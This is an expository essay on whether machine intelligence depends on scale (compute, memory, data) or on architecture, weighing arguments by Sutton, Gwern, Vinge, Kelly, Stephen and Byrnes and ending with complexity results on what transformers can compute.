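# Does Intelligence Come from Scale or from Architecture? Compute, Memory and the Case of Associative Memory

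## The question and the terms it needs

Why is one system more intelligent than another? According to the capacity view, a human outthinks a mouse, and a large language model outperforms a small one, mainly because the more intelligent system computes more, stores more and has learned from more data. According to the structure view, some levels of intelligence need a particular organisation of parts, and a system without it will not reach them however much compute, memory or data it has. People who take the structure view often point to associative memory, the human ability to recover a whole memory from a fragment of it or from something linked to it, as when a few notes bring back a song.

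The dispute matters most for superintelligence, meaning a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. If scale is enough, building such a system is a matter of adding chips, electricity and data, but otherwise it depends on a discovery that nobody can schedule.

Neither view needs intelligence to be a single quantity, like temperature. *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that it isn't, and that more hardware may not always produce a smarter machine. The page also says that a clear, qualitative gap still separates humans from chimpanzees. The question of scale or architecture requires only that some differences in ability are wide enough, across enough tasks, to call for an explanation.

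### Networks, training and size

An artificial neural network is in effect a very long formula whose constants are set by training rather than by hand. It consists of layers of simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum on through a simple function. The formula's constants, called parameters, are these weights and a few other adjustable numbers. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey for policymakers, that the training algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes, over billions or trillions of examples.

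For a language model, the example is a stretch of text and the task is to predict what comes next. The model predicts tokens, each of which may be a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. For instance, a model may process "unbelievable" as "un", "believe" and "able" (USCC, *AI Technology Stack Glossary*, 2026).

Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. The model assigns a probability to every possible token, and its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that came next. If that probability was one half, the loss is about 0.69; if it was one in a hundred, the loss is about 4.6. A model's overall loss is the average over a large body of text. No model can bring it to zero, because most sentences could continue in several ways. The reducible loss is the part that a better model could remove. A scaling law is a fitted formula for how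 loss falls as parameters, data or training compute grow.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a training run takes. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as the multiplication of two numbers. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) uses a common estimate,

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens in the training data. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and roughly four to work out the corrections. A model with one billion parameters and twenty billion tokens of training text therefore needs about $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP. The formula also shows why "bigger" is ambiguous: a developer can spend the same compute on a large model that sees little text or on a small one that sees a lot.

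Running a trained model is called inference. Developers normally freeze the parameters when training ends, so a chatbot uses them to answer a question without changing them. Inference also uses compute. Reasoning systems, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, use more of it per question than systems that answer immediately.

So capacity has several parts. *Context Scaling* (2026) distinguishes three budgets: the investment in training, the compute used for each decision, and the effort spent gathering and selecting the information the model receives for that decision. Parameter count can also mislead, because a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters to process each token. Two models with equal parameter counts may therefore do very different amounts of arithmetic per token. When somebody claims that scale explains a result, it helps to ask which of these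 quantities grew.

### Transformers and recurrent models

Most large language models are transformers, an architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. A transformer turns each token of its input into a vector, which is a list of numbers (512 of them in the original base model), adds information about the token's position, and passes all the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part; many authors count these as layers in their own right. In the attention part, the network computes three new vectors from each position: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at the others, converts the match scores into weights that add up to one, and returns the mix of the values under those weights. In matrix form this is

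$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V,$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values, $d_k$ is the length of a key, and softmax is the function that turns scores into weights. When the model generates text, each position can draw only on itself and on earlier positions. The feed-forward part then processes every position separately, with the same parameters each time: it multiplies the vector by one table of parameters, sets negative results to zero, and multiplies by a second table. After the last layer the network converts the result into a probability for each possible next token. The context window is the largest number of tokens that the model can take in at once; a window of "128k" holds 131,072.

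A recurrent model, the usual choice for language before 2017, reads one token at a time and carries a summary forward. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, write the step as

$$h_t = f(Uh_{t-1} + Wx_t + b).$$

Here $x_t$ is the current token, $h_{t-1}$ the summary so far, $h_t$ the new summary, and $U$, $W$ and $b$ are parameters that stay the same at every step. The summary, or hidden state, is the same size after ten thousand words as after ten. The model rewrites it at every step, so it has to preserve whatever it will need later in the same small space. A well-known variant, the long short-term memory network, adds gates that control how much of the old state each step keeps, which helps, although the state still has a fixed size.

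Researchers first added attention to recurrent translation models so that the part that wrote the translation could use all the states of the part that had read the sentence. Vaswani and colleagues removed the recurrence and kept the attention. Their model, the transformer, keeps a separate key and value for every token in the window, so its store grows with the text, and any position can reach any other in a single step. In a recurrent model, information from the first word has to pass through every intermediate step to reach the last. But if the text doubles in length, a transformer's query–key comparisons roughly quadruple, while a recurrent model's work only doubles. A transformer can also process all the tokens of a training text in parallel, which suits the graphics chips used for training, whereas a recurrent model has to finish each step before starting the next.

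A system's architecture is its fixed plan: its parts, their connections and the operations they perform. Architecture is distinct from size, so this report treats a transformer with six layers and one with a hundred as having the same architecture. It is also distinct from what a system has learned. Two copies of one design have the same architecture even if one is trained on French and the other on chess games.

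### Three things called memory

"Give the machine more memory" can mean at least three things, and people arguing about scale often switch between them. Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) complain in *Memory for Large Language Models* that researchers use the word "memory" ambiguously for mechanisms at quite different levels.

Hardware memory is the storage on and around the chips. It holds the parameters and intermediate results while the processor works, and its size and speed limit which models a company can run. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, ten billion parameters fill 20 gigabytes. Manufacturers build high-bandwidth memory from stacked chips and place it close to the processor to keep the processor from waiting for data. Extra hardware memory makes room for a larger model or a longer text but does not change what a model has learned.

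Parametric memory is the information a model stores in its parameters during training. A model uses it to answer that Paris is the capital of France without consulting a document. *AI Meets Brain* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey that compares memory in brains and in language models, describes two weaknesses. First, parametric memory contains nothing from after training ended. Second, the model stores information as tendencies to produce certain words, not as exact records, so it can produce a fluent falsehood when it lacks a fact.

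Run-time memory is whatever the model can consult while it works: the text in a transformer's context window, the hidden state of a recurrent model, or documents that a search program fetches from outside. A model that reads a contract and then reports the tenant's name uses run-time memory, since nothing about that tenant was in its training data. Liang and colleagues call the context window the model's working memory, after the psychologists' term for the few items a person can hold in mind and manipulate at once. They call outside documents external memory. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the two are hard to separate in practice. The model normally uses a fetched document by reading it in the context window.

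The three kinds of memory do not grow together. A model can be given a longer context window without gaining any facts in its parameters, or more parameters without a longer window. Specialists also disagree about which of the three count as memory. Liang and colleagues treat parametric memory as the most fundamental form that a language model has, but the survey by Zhoubian and colleagues counts only mechanisms that store and retrieve information beyond the fixed parameters.

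Associative memory refers to how a system finds an item, not where it stores it. An ordinary computer program finds data by address, the numbered location where the data sit. An associative memory finds an item from part of its content or from another item linked to it. The Hopfield network of 1982 is the classic artificial example. Two systems could therefore hold the same number of facts but differ greatly in what they can retrieve from a partial cue, which is why associative memory appeals to people who think intelligence depends on more than capacity.

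### Two views, strong and moderate

The strong form of the capacity view is that any system that can learn at all will reach any level of intelligence, given enough computation, memory and data. The moderate form is that most of the differences in intelligence among existing systems come from differences in those resources.

People who argue for the capacity view usually quote *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. The main lesson he drew from seventy years of AI research was that general methods that can use more computation win in the end, "and by a large margin". He was not defending the strong form of the view, though. He praises methods that keep improving as computation grows, naming search and learning. He criticizes building human knowledge of chess or speech into a program, but still wants designers to build in what he calls meta-methods, procedures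 that can find such knowledge for themselves. His praise does not extend to methods that stop improving as computers get faster, and whether a method stops may well depend on its architecture.

The strong form of the structure view says that some levels of intelligence need a particular organisation, and that scale alone can never make up for its absence. But training also produces organisation inside the parameters, without changing the architecture. A defender of the strong form must therefore hold both that the missing organisation is necessary and that learning within the existing architecture cannot produce it.

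*If Intelligence Isn't Binary, What Is It?*, an essay on Substack, states the structure view in general terms. It treats intelligence as a property of information-processing architectures and lists working memory, executive organisation and motivation among the things that matter. David Stephen, in an article for Irish Tech News, stops short of the strong form, suggesting only that progress towards superintelligence may stall without a new memory architecture similar to the human brain's.

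According to the moderate structure view, scale helps only after someone has found the right architecture. Zhoubian and colleagues take a similar position. They attribute much of the success of language models to scaling, but also call memory an "equally fundamental architectural dimension".

The two strong forms contradict each other, but both could be false. They would be if adding resources produced intelligence in some learning architectures but not in others. The moderate forms are compatible. Suppose models of design A gain ten points on some test with every tenfold increase in training compute, while models of design B gain at the same rate until they reach 30 points and then stop. Developers notice this and abandon B. Anyone who now compares the models in use finds only A, in many sizes, and correctly concludes that nearly all the differences in score come from compute. A historian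 of the field would also be correct to conclude that large budgets were of little use until somebody invented A.

Both conclusions follow from the same two curves, because how much of a difference scale "explains" depends on which systems are compared. Similarly, plants grown from cuttings of one parent differ only because of soil and water, so a gardener can't learn from them how much breeding matters. That leaves the moderates to argue about whether present architectures are more like A or like B at levels of ability that no machine has yet reached, and whether the human brain has a component that training would not produce in those architectures.

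### What could tell the views apart

Animal brains vary in both size and layout, so comparing species offers evidence on the question. If ability tracked the number of neurons across lineages with different brain layouts, that would support the capacity view. Sharp differences in ability between brains of similar size but different organisation would support the structure view. These comparisons are difficult because size and wiring tend to change together, and a test that is fair to a crow may not be fair to an ape.

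A theorem can show that a network will never be able to do something, which no experiment can show. For example, a proof might establish that a network of a given design and size cannot recall more than a certain number of items, or that a design cannot perform some task however large the network is. Proofs that a design could in principle compute something support the capacity view less than they seem to, because they don't guarantee that training will find the right parameters or that anyone could afford to try.

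Scaling experiments measure the effects of scale and architecture directly. Researchers train one architecture at many sizes and fit a scaling law, or they hold data and compute fixed and change the architecture. The most important result is whether the gap between two designs stays constant, shrinks or widens as both grow. If more compute can close the gap, the designs differ in how much compute they need to reach the same performance. But these experiments usually use far less compute than training the largest models does, and they often measure loss, whose relation to intelligence is a separate question.

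Finally, critics have predicted in print that models of the current type would fail at certain tasks, and these predictions can be checked against later models. Each success counts against the strong structure view. A failure that lasted through many increases in scale would support it, though never conclusively, since the next increase might bring success. The effect of scale alone is also hard to isolate, because developers change the training data, the training methods, the surrounding software and sometimes the architecture between one model and the next. Bengio and colleagues note that the public knows little about how most of the advanced models came about.

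## The arguments that capacity is enough and that it is not

Most of the well-known arguments about scale and architecture come from essays whose writers ran no experiments of their own and did not number their premises, so the lists below are reconstructions. A serious objection follows each premise, with a reply where one exists.

### The bitter lesson

Sutton argues from the history of AI.

1. Computation keeps getting cheaper, so researchers soon have far more of it.

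He bases this on a generalised Moore's law, under which the cost of a unit of computation has fallen exponentially for decades. He thinks most researchers work as if the computation available to them were fixed, which would make human knowledge one of the few things they could add to improve a program. But over a slightly longer time than a typical project lasts, much more computation becomes available. The trend could slow, since it depends on chip manufacturing. A slowdown would delay the methods that need computation, but it wouldn't show that they were the wrong methods.

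2. Methods that exploit computation have repeatedly beaten methods that rely on human knowledge.

Sutton gives four cases. The chess program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive, deep search through possible moves. Researchers who had tried to build an understanding of chess into their programs objected that people don't play that way. Go followed about twenty years later, with programs that also used search but learned a value function, which estimates how good a position is, by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored a competition in the 1970s. Entrants that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to hidden Markov models, which are statistical models that treat speech as the output of a sequence of unseen states. Deep learning later did better still, with less human knowledge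 and more computation. In computer vision, neural networks that use convolution replaced programs that looked for edges or simple solid shapes.

Convolution is an awkward example for the capacity view because it is an architectural choice that encodes a fact about the visual world. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in an image, so a filter that detects an ear in one corner can detect it in another. Tree search and attention are designs too, though Sutton's essay doesn't discuss attention. In all four of the essay's cases, the winning method used more computation than the losing one and also worked differently, so the results don't show how much each difference contributed. To find out, someone would have to run the old speech programs on modern computers and the modern designs on old ones.

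Sutton can reply that the winning designs were far more general than what they replaced. Convolution works for ears and for traffic lights, whereas a table of phonemes is useless outside speech. This is a good answer to people who want to write human knowledge into programs by hand, but a weaker one to the moderate structure view, because someone had to find the general designs first.

3. The pattern will hold for the problems that remain.

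According to Sutton, search and learning seem to "scale arbitrarily". In *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, the economist Brad DeLong (2025) asks which problems resemble search and learning closely enough for this to work, and what researchers should do about the others when present methods reach diminishing returns. Chess has exact rules and a result, and a recording of speech has a correct transcript, but there is no comparable standard for deciding which scientific question deserves ten years of work. Sutton could reply that specialists in each of his four fields also thought, wrongly, that their problem needed human insight. These cases support his view, although he picked them. Even if computation-heavy methods beat the alternatives in every future contest, they may still fall short of superintelligence.

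### The scaling hypothesis

In May 2020, OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the essayist Gwern built a general argument on the model's ability to learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt, which nobody had designed it to do. This ability impressed him more than the model's store of facts.

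1. A system that predicted text as well as people do would need the abilities that people used to write it.

Gwern follows a model through its training and measures its error in bits per character. Random guessing gives an error of 8 bits. The error falls to about 5 when the model has learned how often each letter occurs, and to 3 or 4 when it can spell. At around 2 bits its sentences start to make sense. Humans score about 0.7. The last improvements are small in bits but hard to achieve. Always referring to a woman named Janelle as "she", instead of choosing between "he" and "she" at random, lowers the error by less than 0.02 bits per character. A model also has to learn something about freezers to predict that ice cream in one will freeze and not melt.

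Gwern accepts the logic but never found it convincing by itself. Computer scientists know of algorithms that could in theory solve any problem but would need a computer bigger than the universe. Perfect prediction might be similarly impractical. The premise describes a system at the end of training but doesn't show that training will ever produce it.

2. Training larger networks on more data will in fact produce those abilities.

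Gwern argues that networks learn simple shortcuts first. A network can probably memorise tens of thousands of separate sums in the space that a general procedure for addition would take up. But it can't memorise every sum in a large part of the internet, so after enough examples the procedure takes less space than memorising. As evidence, he cited GPT-3's loss, which fell roughly as a formula fitted to smaller models had forecast. He put that loss at about 1.73 and calculated that another thousandfold increase in compute would bring it to about 1.24.

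He gives the best list of objections himself. The world might not contain enough text, or the networks might have to be impossibly large. They might keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason. Or abstraction might require "an entirely different architecture", in which case existing models would level off at a poor standard whatever anyone did. This last objection is the strong structure view, stated here by one of the best-known advocates of scaling. He replied that GPT-3 had worked. That answered the objection only up to the size of GPT-3, and answering it beyond that would take larger models.

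3. Researchers already have an architecture that scales.

Gwern's strong scaling hypothesis holds that "once we find a scalable architecture like self-attention or convolutions", ever larger networks will develop ever more sophisticated behaviour. He contrasts it with a weak hypothesis, which he attributes to the AI company DeepMind as it was in 2020, that researchers have to invent the equivalents of the brain's modules one at a time, although each module can then grow. Both hypotheses require somebody to find an architecture first, but they differ in how much has to be found. So even the strong hypothesis is closer to the moderate structure view than to the claim that any learning system would do.

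The argument becomes circular if people call a design scalable only as long as it keeps improving, because then no failure can count against the hypothesis. Gwern partly avoids this by naming designs. He thinks recurrent models would probably have worked too, and that the advantage of transformers is mostly efficiency. He also notes that fully connected networks, which use neither attention nor convolution, do surprisingly well on many tasks. If he is right, many architectures are adequate, and the choice among them affects cost more than performance.

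### Intelligence as operations, memory and compression

A blunter argument, familiar from online forums, does without the history and the theory of training.

1. Intelligence, in the sense in which one person has more of it than another, depends on three quantities: operations per second, memory space and the power to compress.

Compression here means finding a short general rule that covers many cases, as the rule for forming plurals replaces a long list of words. The hardware does not determine this third quantity. Two programs on the same computer can compress the same file to very different sizes because they use different algorithms. The argument was supposed to show that the algorithm hardly matters, but one of its three quantities depends on the algorithm. A defender could reply that current learning systems already compress well enough and are limited only by speed and memory. That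 may be true, but it needs evidence of the kind Gwern offered.

2. More operations and more memory always buy more intelligence.

Supporters compare thinking with statistical sampling. If someone estimates an average from $n$ random samples, the typical error is

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\sigma$ measures how much the individual samples vary. Another sample always helps a little. However, to make the error ten times smaller, the statistician needs a hundred times as many samples, so "always" soon becomes expensive. There is a second problem. Suppose a computer has the results of ten tosses of a bent coin. With more processing it can work out what those ten tosses imply to any number of decimal places, and it still has only ten tosses.

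The obvious reply is that a powerful machine can collect more data, for instance from the internet. This reply is consistent with the capacity view, which counts training data among the resources, but not with the blunt version, which holds that adding processors and storage is enough.

### Not sufficient, or not the limit now

People who argue that capacity is not enough often switch between two claims. "Capacity is not sufficient" means that no amount of extra compute, memory or data would bring a given design to some level of ability. "Capacity is not the limit now" means only that something else is currently holding progress back. A bakery whose one oven is always full gains nothing from more flour this week, but it may run short of flour after it buys a second oven. People also argue that more capacity would be too expensive and then conclude that it would not work. Advocates of scale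 make a similar leap when they observe that more compute helps now and conclude that it will go on helping.

### The fast dog, and speed versus quality

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) imagined a dog's mind running many times faster than normal and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He evidently expected the answer to be no.

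1. Speed changes how soon a mind reaches a conclusion, not which conclusions it can reach.

Extra time gives a learning mind extra experience, so speed could widen the range of conclusions it can reach, as long as it has room to store what it learns. Vinge's dog has no room to spare, because he speeds up its brain without enlarging it. His thought experiment therefore isolates the effect of speed and is a poor test of capacity. He adds in passing that a dog mind that somebody had "cleverly rewired" before speeding it up might do something different. He doesn't discuss the case on which the capacity and structure views disagree, a dog whose brain has the same wiring plan but ten times the neurons. Citing him against scale in general treats an argument that speed is not sufficient as an argument that capacity is not sufficient.

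2. A fast dog would never arrive at human insight.

Nobody has run the experiment, and the intuition may rest partly on dogs' lack of language and schools. A human who spent a thousand years alone from birth might not discover much either. A defender of Vinge can answer that dogs have lived with people for thousands of years and have learned very little of what we know.

3. A mind far above ours would therefore have to be more than a fast human mind.

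Vinge calls a speeded-up human-level mind "weak superhumanity" and contrasts it with "strong superhumanity", which he admits is hard to describe precisely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a similar distinction in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Speed superintelligence*, Pablo's entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, gives Bostrom's definition of the first kind as a mind that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. *Quality superintelligence*, by Pablo and Leo, defines a quality superintelligence as one that is at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent".

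The second definition leaves open what "qualitatively" means and how to measure it. *Superintelligence 5*, the guide for an online reading group on Bostrom's chapter, suggests further research into better measures that separate quality from speed. The definition also doesn't mention architecture, so a machine's quality might come from a new design or from a network a thousand times larger. Bostrom's distinction therefore supports the structure view only if size cannot produce quality, which is the point in dispute.

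Speed alone might still be enough to change the world. Vinge imagines a prisoner whose guards think a million times more slowly than he does. One week for the guards is about 19,000 years for the prisoner, and Vinge has little doubt that the prisoner would talk his way out. Vinge also expects progress towards superhuman machines to depend largely on better hardware, and thinks the software will be tricky enough to delay them until computers are substantially more powerful than brains.

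### Kelly's many dimensions

In the *Wired* article *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kevin Kelly (2017) attacks the idea of superhuman AI. He doubts that intelligence is a single thing that either scale or architecture could increase.

1. Intelligence has many dimensions, and no single scale runs through them.

A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do. Kelly says nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence, and he concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

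The conclusion doesn't follow, because superintelligence doesn't need a single scale. A decathlon has ten events and no common unit, but an athlete who wins all ten is better than the others on any reasonable scoring. *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?* similarly argues that limits and complications are real but are no reason to expect AI to stop close to the human range.

2. No system can be best at everything, because all engineering involves trade-offs.

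Kelly compares minds with industrial machines. Machines as a class now beat people at every physical feat, but no single machine beats the average person at all of them. He takes it as a rule that a general-purpose device can't outperform specialised ones. This trade-off is real when the budget is fixed, but a designer with a hundred times the budget may be able to build a general-purpose device that beats the older specialised ones at their own tasks. Kelly can answer that a specialised device built with the larger budget would do better still, and he is probably right, but a superintelligence has to beat people, not every possible specialised device.

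3. Every dimension of intelligence has a limit.

Kelly argues that temperature, space and speed are all finite, so reason is presumably finite too, and he asks why the limit could not be us. It could be, but the existence of a limit is no evidence that we have reached it. The speed of light is also a limit, and trains travel far below it. Kelly himself says that machines already exceed us at arithmetic and, in one respect, at memory, so we were not the limit in at least those dimensions.

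4. The resources that go into AI grow exponentially, and the results do not.

Kelly read the evidence this way in 2017. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, a prominent believer in rapid progress, had told him that each further level of ability takes an exponential increase in computation and in the complexity of the algorithms. Kelly treats this as almost the opposite of an intelligence explosion. It may well be bad news for anyone who expects one, but it is still compatible with the capacity view, since results that improve steadily as computation multiplies do respond to capacity, even if each gain takes much more of it.

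Kelly makes a similar argument about hardware. Computer scientists hold that all sufficiently powerful computers can carry out the same computations, given unlimited memory and time. Kelly rightly points out that nobody has unlimited memory or time, so two very different machines will not be equivalent in practice. He infers that only something very like living tissue would think in a very human way. But his point about limits concerns how much memory and time a machine needs, while his conclusion concerns the kind of thinking it can do. To connect them, he would need some evidence that silicon would take too much extra memory or time to think in a very human way.

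### Stephen's new storage

David Stephen, in *Neuromorphic AI Needs a New Storage*, gives the most direct argument from memory.

1. Human intelligence depends on how the brain stores what it learns.

According to Stephen, the brain keeps most memories in collections of similar things. Someone who sees a door interprets it through a collection of doors in general, without looking up each door separately, and so can quickly decide what to do. Collections also overlap, as the one for doors does with those for wood and safety, and thinking that moves across these overlaps can lead to something new. Stephen indicates that this is a conceptual sketch, and he offers no experiment to support it. A sympathetic reader could reply that psychologists and neuroscientists have long studied associative memory, and that some version of the sketch may be consistent with their findings. The premise would then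 depend on their evidence rather than Stephen's.

2. Digital storage is too specific to form such collections.

Here Stephen seems to confuse a chip's memory with a trained network's memory. A chip keeps every number at its own address, but a trained network spreads what it has learned about doors over many parameters that it also uses for other things. It can also represent similar inputs by similar vectors, whatever the layout of the chip. Stephen half concedes this when he calls deep learning architectures "pervasive relays over data". He could still argue that these learned groupings are poorer than the brain's, but that would be a claim about architecture or training, and a new kind of memory cell would not obviously help. The November 2025 research on flash memory that he cites is about saving power (up to 96 per cent in some operations), not about finding items by their content.

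3. Without storage like the brain's, progress towards superintelligence may stall.

The wording varies within the article: progress "may stall", superintelligence "may be tougher to achieve", and Stephen allows that AI would improve with better compute and algorithms. An obstacle that makes a goal tougher either increases the resources needed to reach it or reflects present limits. Only the strongest reading, that no amount of capacity could compensate for the obstacle, contradicts the capacity view, and nothing in the article supports that reading.

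### Byrnes's brain-like algorithm

Steven Byrnes (2025) makes a more developed case in *Foom & Doom 1*. He works on the safety of "brain-like AGI", artificial general intelligence that learns the way the human brain does, and believes that such a system, rather than a larger language model, will lead to superintelligence.

1. The human brain contains a fairly simple learning algorithm that is powerful enough for science and industry.

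Byrnes describes the cortex, the brain's folded outer surface, as roughly a hundred million repeating units of about six layers each. The units start with random settings and learn. Their design has to be simple enough to fit in a small genome, and evolution had little time to change much between chimpanzees and us. Yet people with this one design invented farming, computers and rockets.

An advocate of capacity can use nearly all of this. If the cortex is one unit repeated a hundred million times, then more units may be what separates us from other primates, and Gwern says that human brains look much like scaled-up primate brains. This poses little problem for Byrnes, who lists more neurons and more speed first when he explains how machines could go beyond human level. He claims that scale can do this only if the algorithm is right.

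2. Language models lack that algorithm and will not reach superintelligence.

According to Byrnes, the power of language models comes almost entirely from imitating human text, which quickly brings them up to existing human knowledge but leaves it unclear how they would get far beyond it. Children who grow up without a grammatical language create one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did, but a language model that had never encountered grammar in training would not. He thinks that extra training on problems with checkable answers won't change the outcome, "not soon, not ever", but he says explicitly that he won't argue for this in the essay.

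The premise that separates him from the scaling camp is therefore mostly an assertion. His other evidence is that no simulation based on existing theories of the cortex can do what a cortex does, so researchers must be missing something important. But even a correct copy of the brain's algorithm might produce nothing interesting without a childhood and other people to imitate, and simulations have neither. People also disagree about what is missing. In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, a reader quotes the researcher Beren Millidge as saying that machine learning has "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex".

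3. Once researchers find the algorithm, they will need very little compute.

Byrnes guesses that a single consumer graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch, with a thousand times less compute than developers were using for language models in 2022. He also guesses that superintelligence would take at most about thirty person-years of research after the first impressive results. One objection is that, with so much money at stake, someone would already have found a method this powerful that needs so little compute. Byrnes grants that such late discoveries are rare, but mentions wheels on suitcases as one that could have come much earlier. He adds that mathematicians have not solved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, despite a million-dollar prize, and that the proof may still turn out to be elegant.

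If all of Byrnes's guesses about compute are right, language models are a thousand times less efficient than they might be, but a system that inefficient can still become intelligent. To conclude that language models will "not ever" do so, he needs the separate claim that imitation has a ceiling, which no saving in compute can establish.

### What would refute them

A few of these premises are largely matters of definition or logic, such as the claims that perfect prediction of text would require understanding and that intelligence has many dimensions. Experiments will not settle these, but could refute the main empirical premises.

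| Premise | Who relies on it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Methods that exploit computation go on winning | Sutton | A field where hand-coded knowledge keeps its lead through several large increases in computation |
| Larger networks with enough data develop reasoning | Gwern | Loss that stops falling well above the human level, or reasoning that stops improving while loss still falls |
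| Speed alone cannot turn a weak mind into a strong one | Vinge | A weak system that, given only more time, matches a much stronger one on hard, unfamiliar problems |
| A general system cannot outperform specialised ones | Kelly | One model that beats the best specialised programs in most fields |
| Digital storage prevents machines from grouping similar things | Stephen | Networks on ordinary chips that group similar things and recall them from partial cues |
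| Language models cannot carry out long, open-ended projects | Byrnes | A language model that founds a company and brings it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help |
| A brain-like algorithm needs little compute | Byrnes | A working equivalent of the cortex that only a large data centre can train |

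## When two architectures differ in kind and when only in cost

Byrnes's thousandfold saving is a difference in the amount of resources needed, while his "not ever" means that no amount would be enough. The word "qualitatively" in the definition of a quality superintelligence could refer to either kind of difference, but computer science can distinguish the two exactly.

Take a task whose problems come in different sizes, such as multiplying two numbers of $n$ digits, and two architectures, A and B. B can have three grades of advantage over A:

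1. A difference in kind: some finished system of design B solves every problem of the task, and no system of design A does, however large.
2. A difference in growth: both designs can do the task, but the ratio of A's cost to B's cost rises without limit as $n$ grows.
3. A constant factor: A costs more, but the ratio never exceeds some fixed number, such as 10 or 1,000.

"Finished" means the parts stay the same as problems get larger, except for any working memory the design allows to grow, such as a transformer's keys and values.

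A network with no nonlinear function between its layers differs in kind from an ordinary one. Even with a million layers, it can't compute whether exactly one of two switches is on. Multiplication by repeated addition differs from the school method in how fast the work grows as the numbers get longer. For two six-digit numbers, the school method takes 36 small multiplications, and repeated addition takes up to a million additions. A chip that runs at half the speed differs only by a constant factor, because it takes twice as long on every problem. More compute can make up for a constant factor, so the strong structure view needs a difference in kind, or growth so steep that nobody could ever supply enough compute.

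### Brackets, universal machines and a table of conversations

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states. It reads one symbol at a time, and its current state and the symbol together determine its next state. Suppose it has to check whether round and square brackets nest correctly, as they do in ([]()). It must keep track of which brackets are open and in what order, so it needs a separate state for every possible list of open brackets. For nesting up to 20 deep there are about two million such lists, and each further level doubles the number. An automaton of any size therefore fails on some string with deeper nesting. A stack is a store that a machine can add to or remove from only at the top. A machine with a stack can put each opening bracket on it and remove that bracket when the matching one arrives, so one small program works at every depth.

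This is a difference in kind, but an automaton with two million states is enough for someone who never needs more than 20 levels. If the problems have a maximum size, the difference in kind becomes a difference in how fast each machine must grow as that maximum increases.

Many differences in kind disappear if memory and time are unlimited, though, as Kelly said, nobody has unlimited memory or time. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, is a finite automaton with one or more tapes that it can write on and extend without limit. A universal Turing machine can imitate every other computer. But the number of steps can still grow at different rates on different machines. A machine with one tape takes about $n^2$ steps to check whether a text of $n$ characters reads the same backwards, because it has to move back and forth between the two ends. A machine with two tapes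 can copy the text and compare the copies in about $n$ steps.

A lookup table is the extreme case of using memory to produce behaviour. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block imagines a machine built to pass an hour-long Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Programmers list every possible hour-long conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible. Each time the judge types a message, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with the exchange so far and types the next line. Its replies would all be sensible, but Block thinks it would have "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking.

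Block gives a rough estimate of the table's size. If English has $10^{15}$ meaningful sentences of 20 words and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, the table needs $10^{1500}$ entries, more than the number of particles in the universe. Each further sentence multiplies it by $10^{15}$. Block replies that his argument needs only a logically possible machine. That is enough to show that behaviour alone does not define intelligence, but it doesn't help someone who wants to build an intelligent machine. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) argues that how efficiently a machine can compute something matters to philosophy too, including the debate about whether machines can think.

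One could therefore require an intelligent system to avoid exponential growth in the resources it needs. Block objects that human brains might fail this test, since they may only postpone that growth long enough for practical purposes. He is probably right that nobody can rule this out, so a comparison of real systems should focus on how their resource needs grow over the range of problems they will meet.

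### What a transformer can do in one pass

The number of layers in a transformer is fixed before training, so a longer text requires more operations in parallel but not more in sequence. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, explain that this makes transformers resemble circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. The relevant class of problems, TC⁰, contains those that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY (whether more than half of the inputs are 1), and may take any number of inputs.

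William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰. Their proof lets the precision of the model's numbers grow with the logarithm of the text's length, which is enough to count positions. David Chiang, in *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024), extended this result to far higher precision than any practical computer would use.

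Nobody has proved that even one problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time (a number of steps bounded by some power of the input's length) lies outside TC⁰. Most researchers believe that many do, and they conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than a class called NC¹, in which the circuit's depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Statements that a transformer "cannot" solve some NC¹ problem usually depend on this conjecture.

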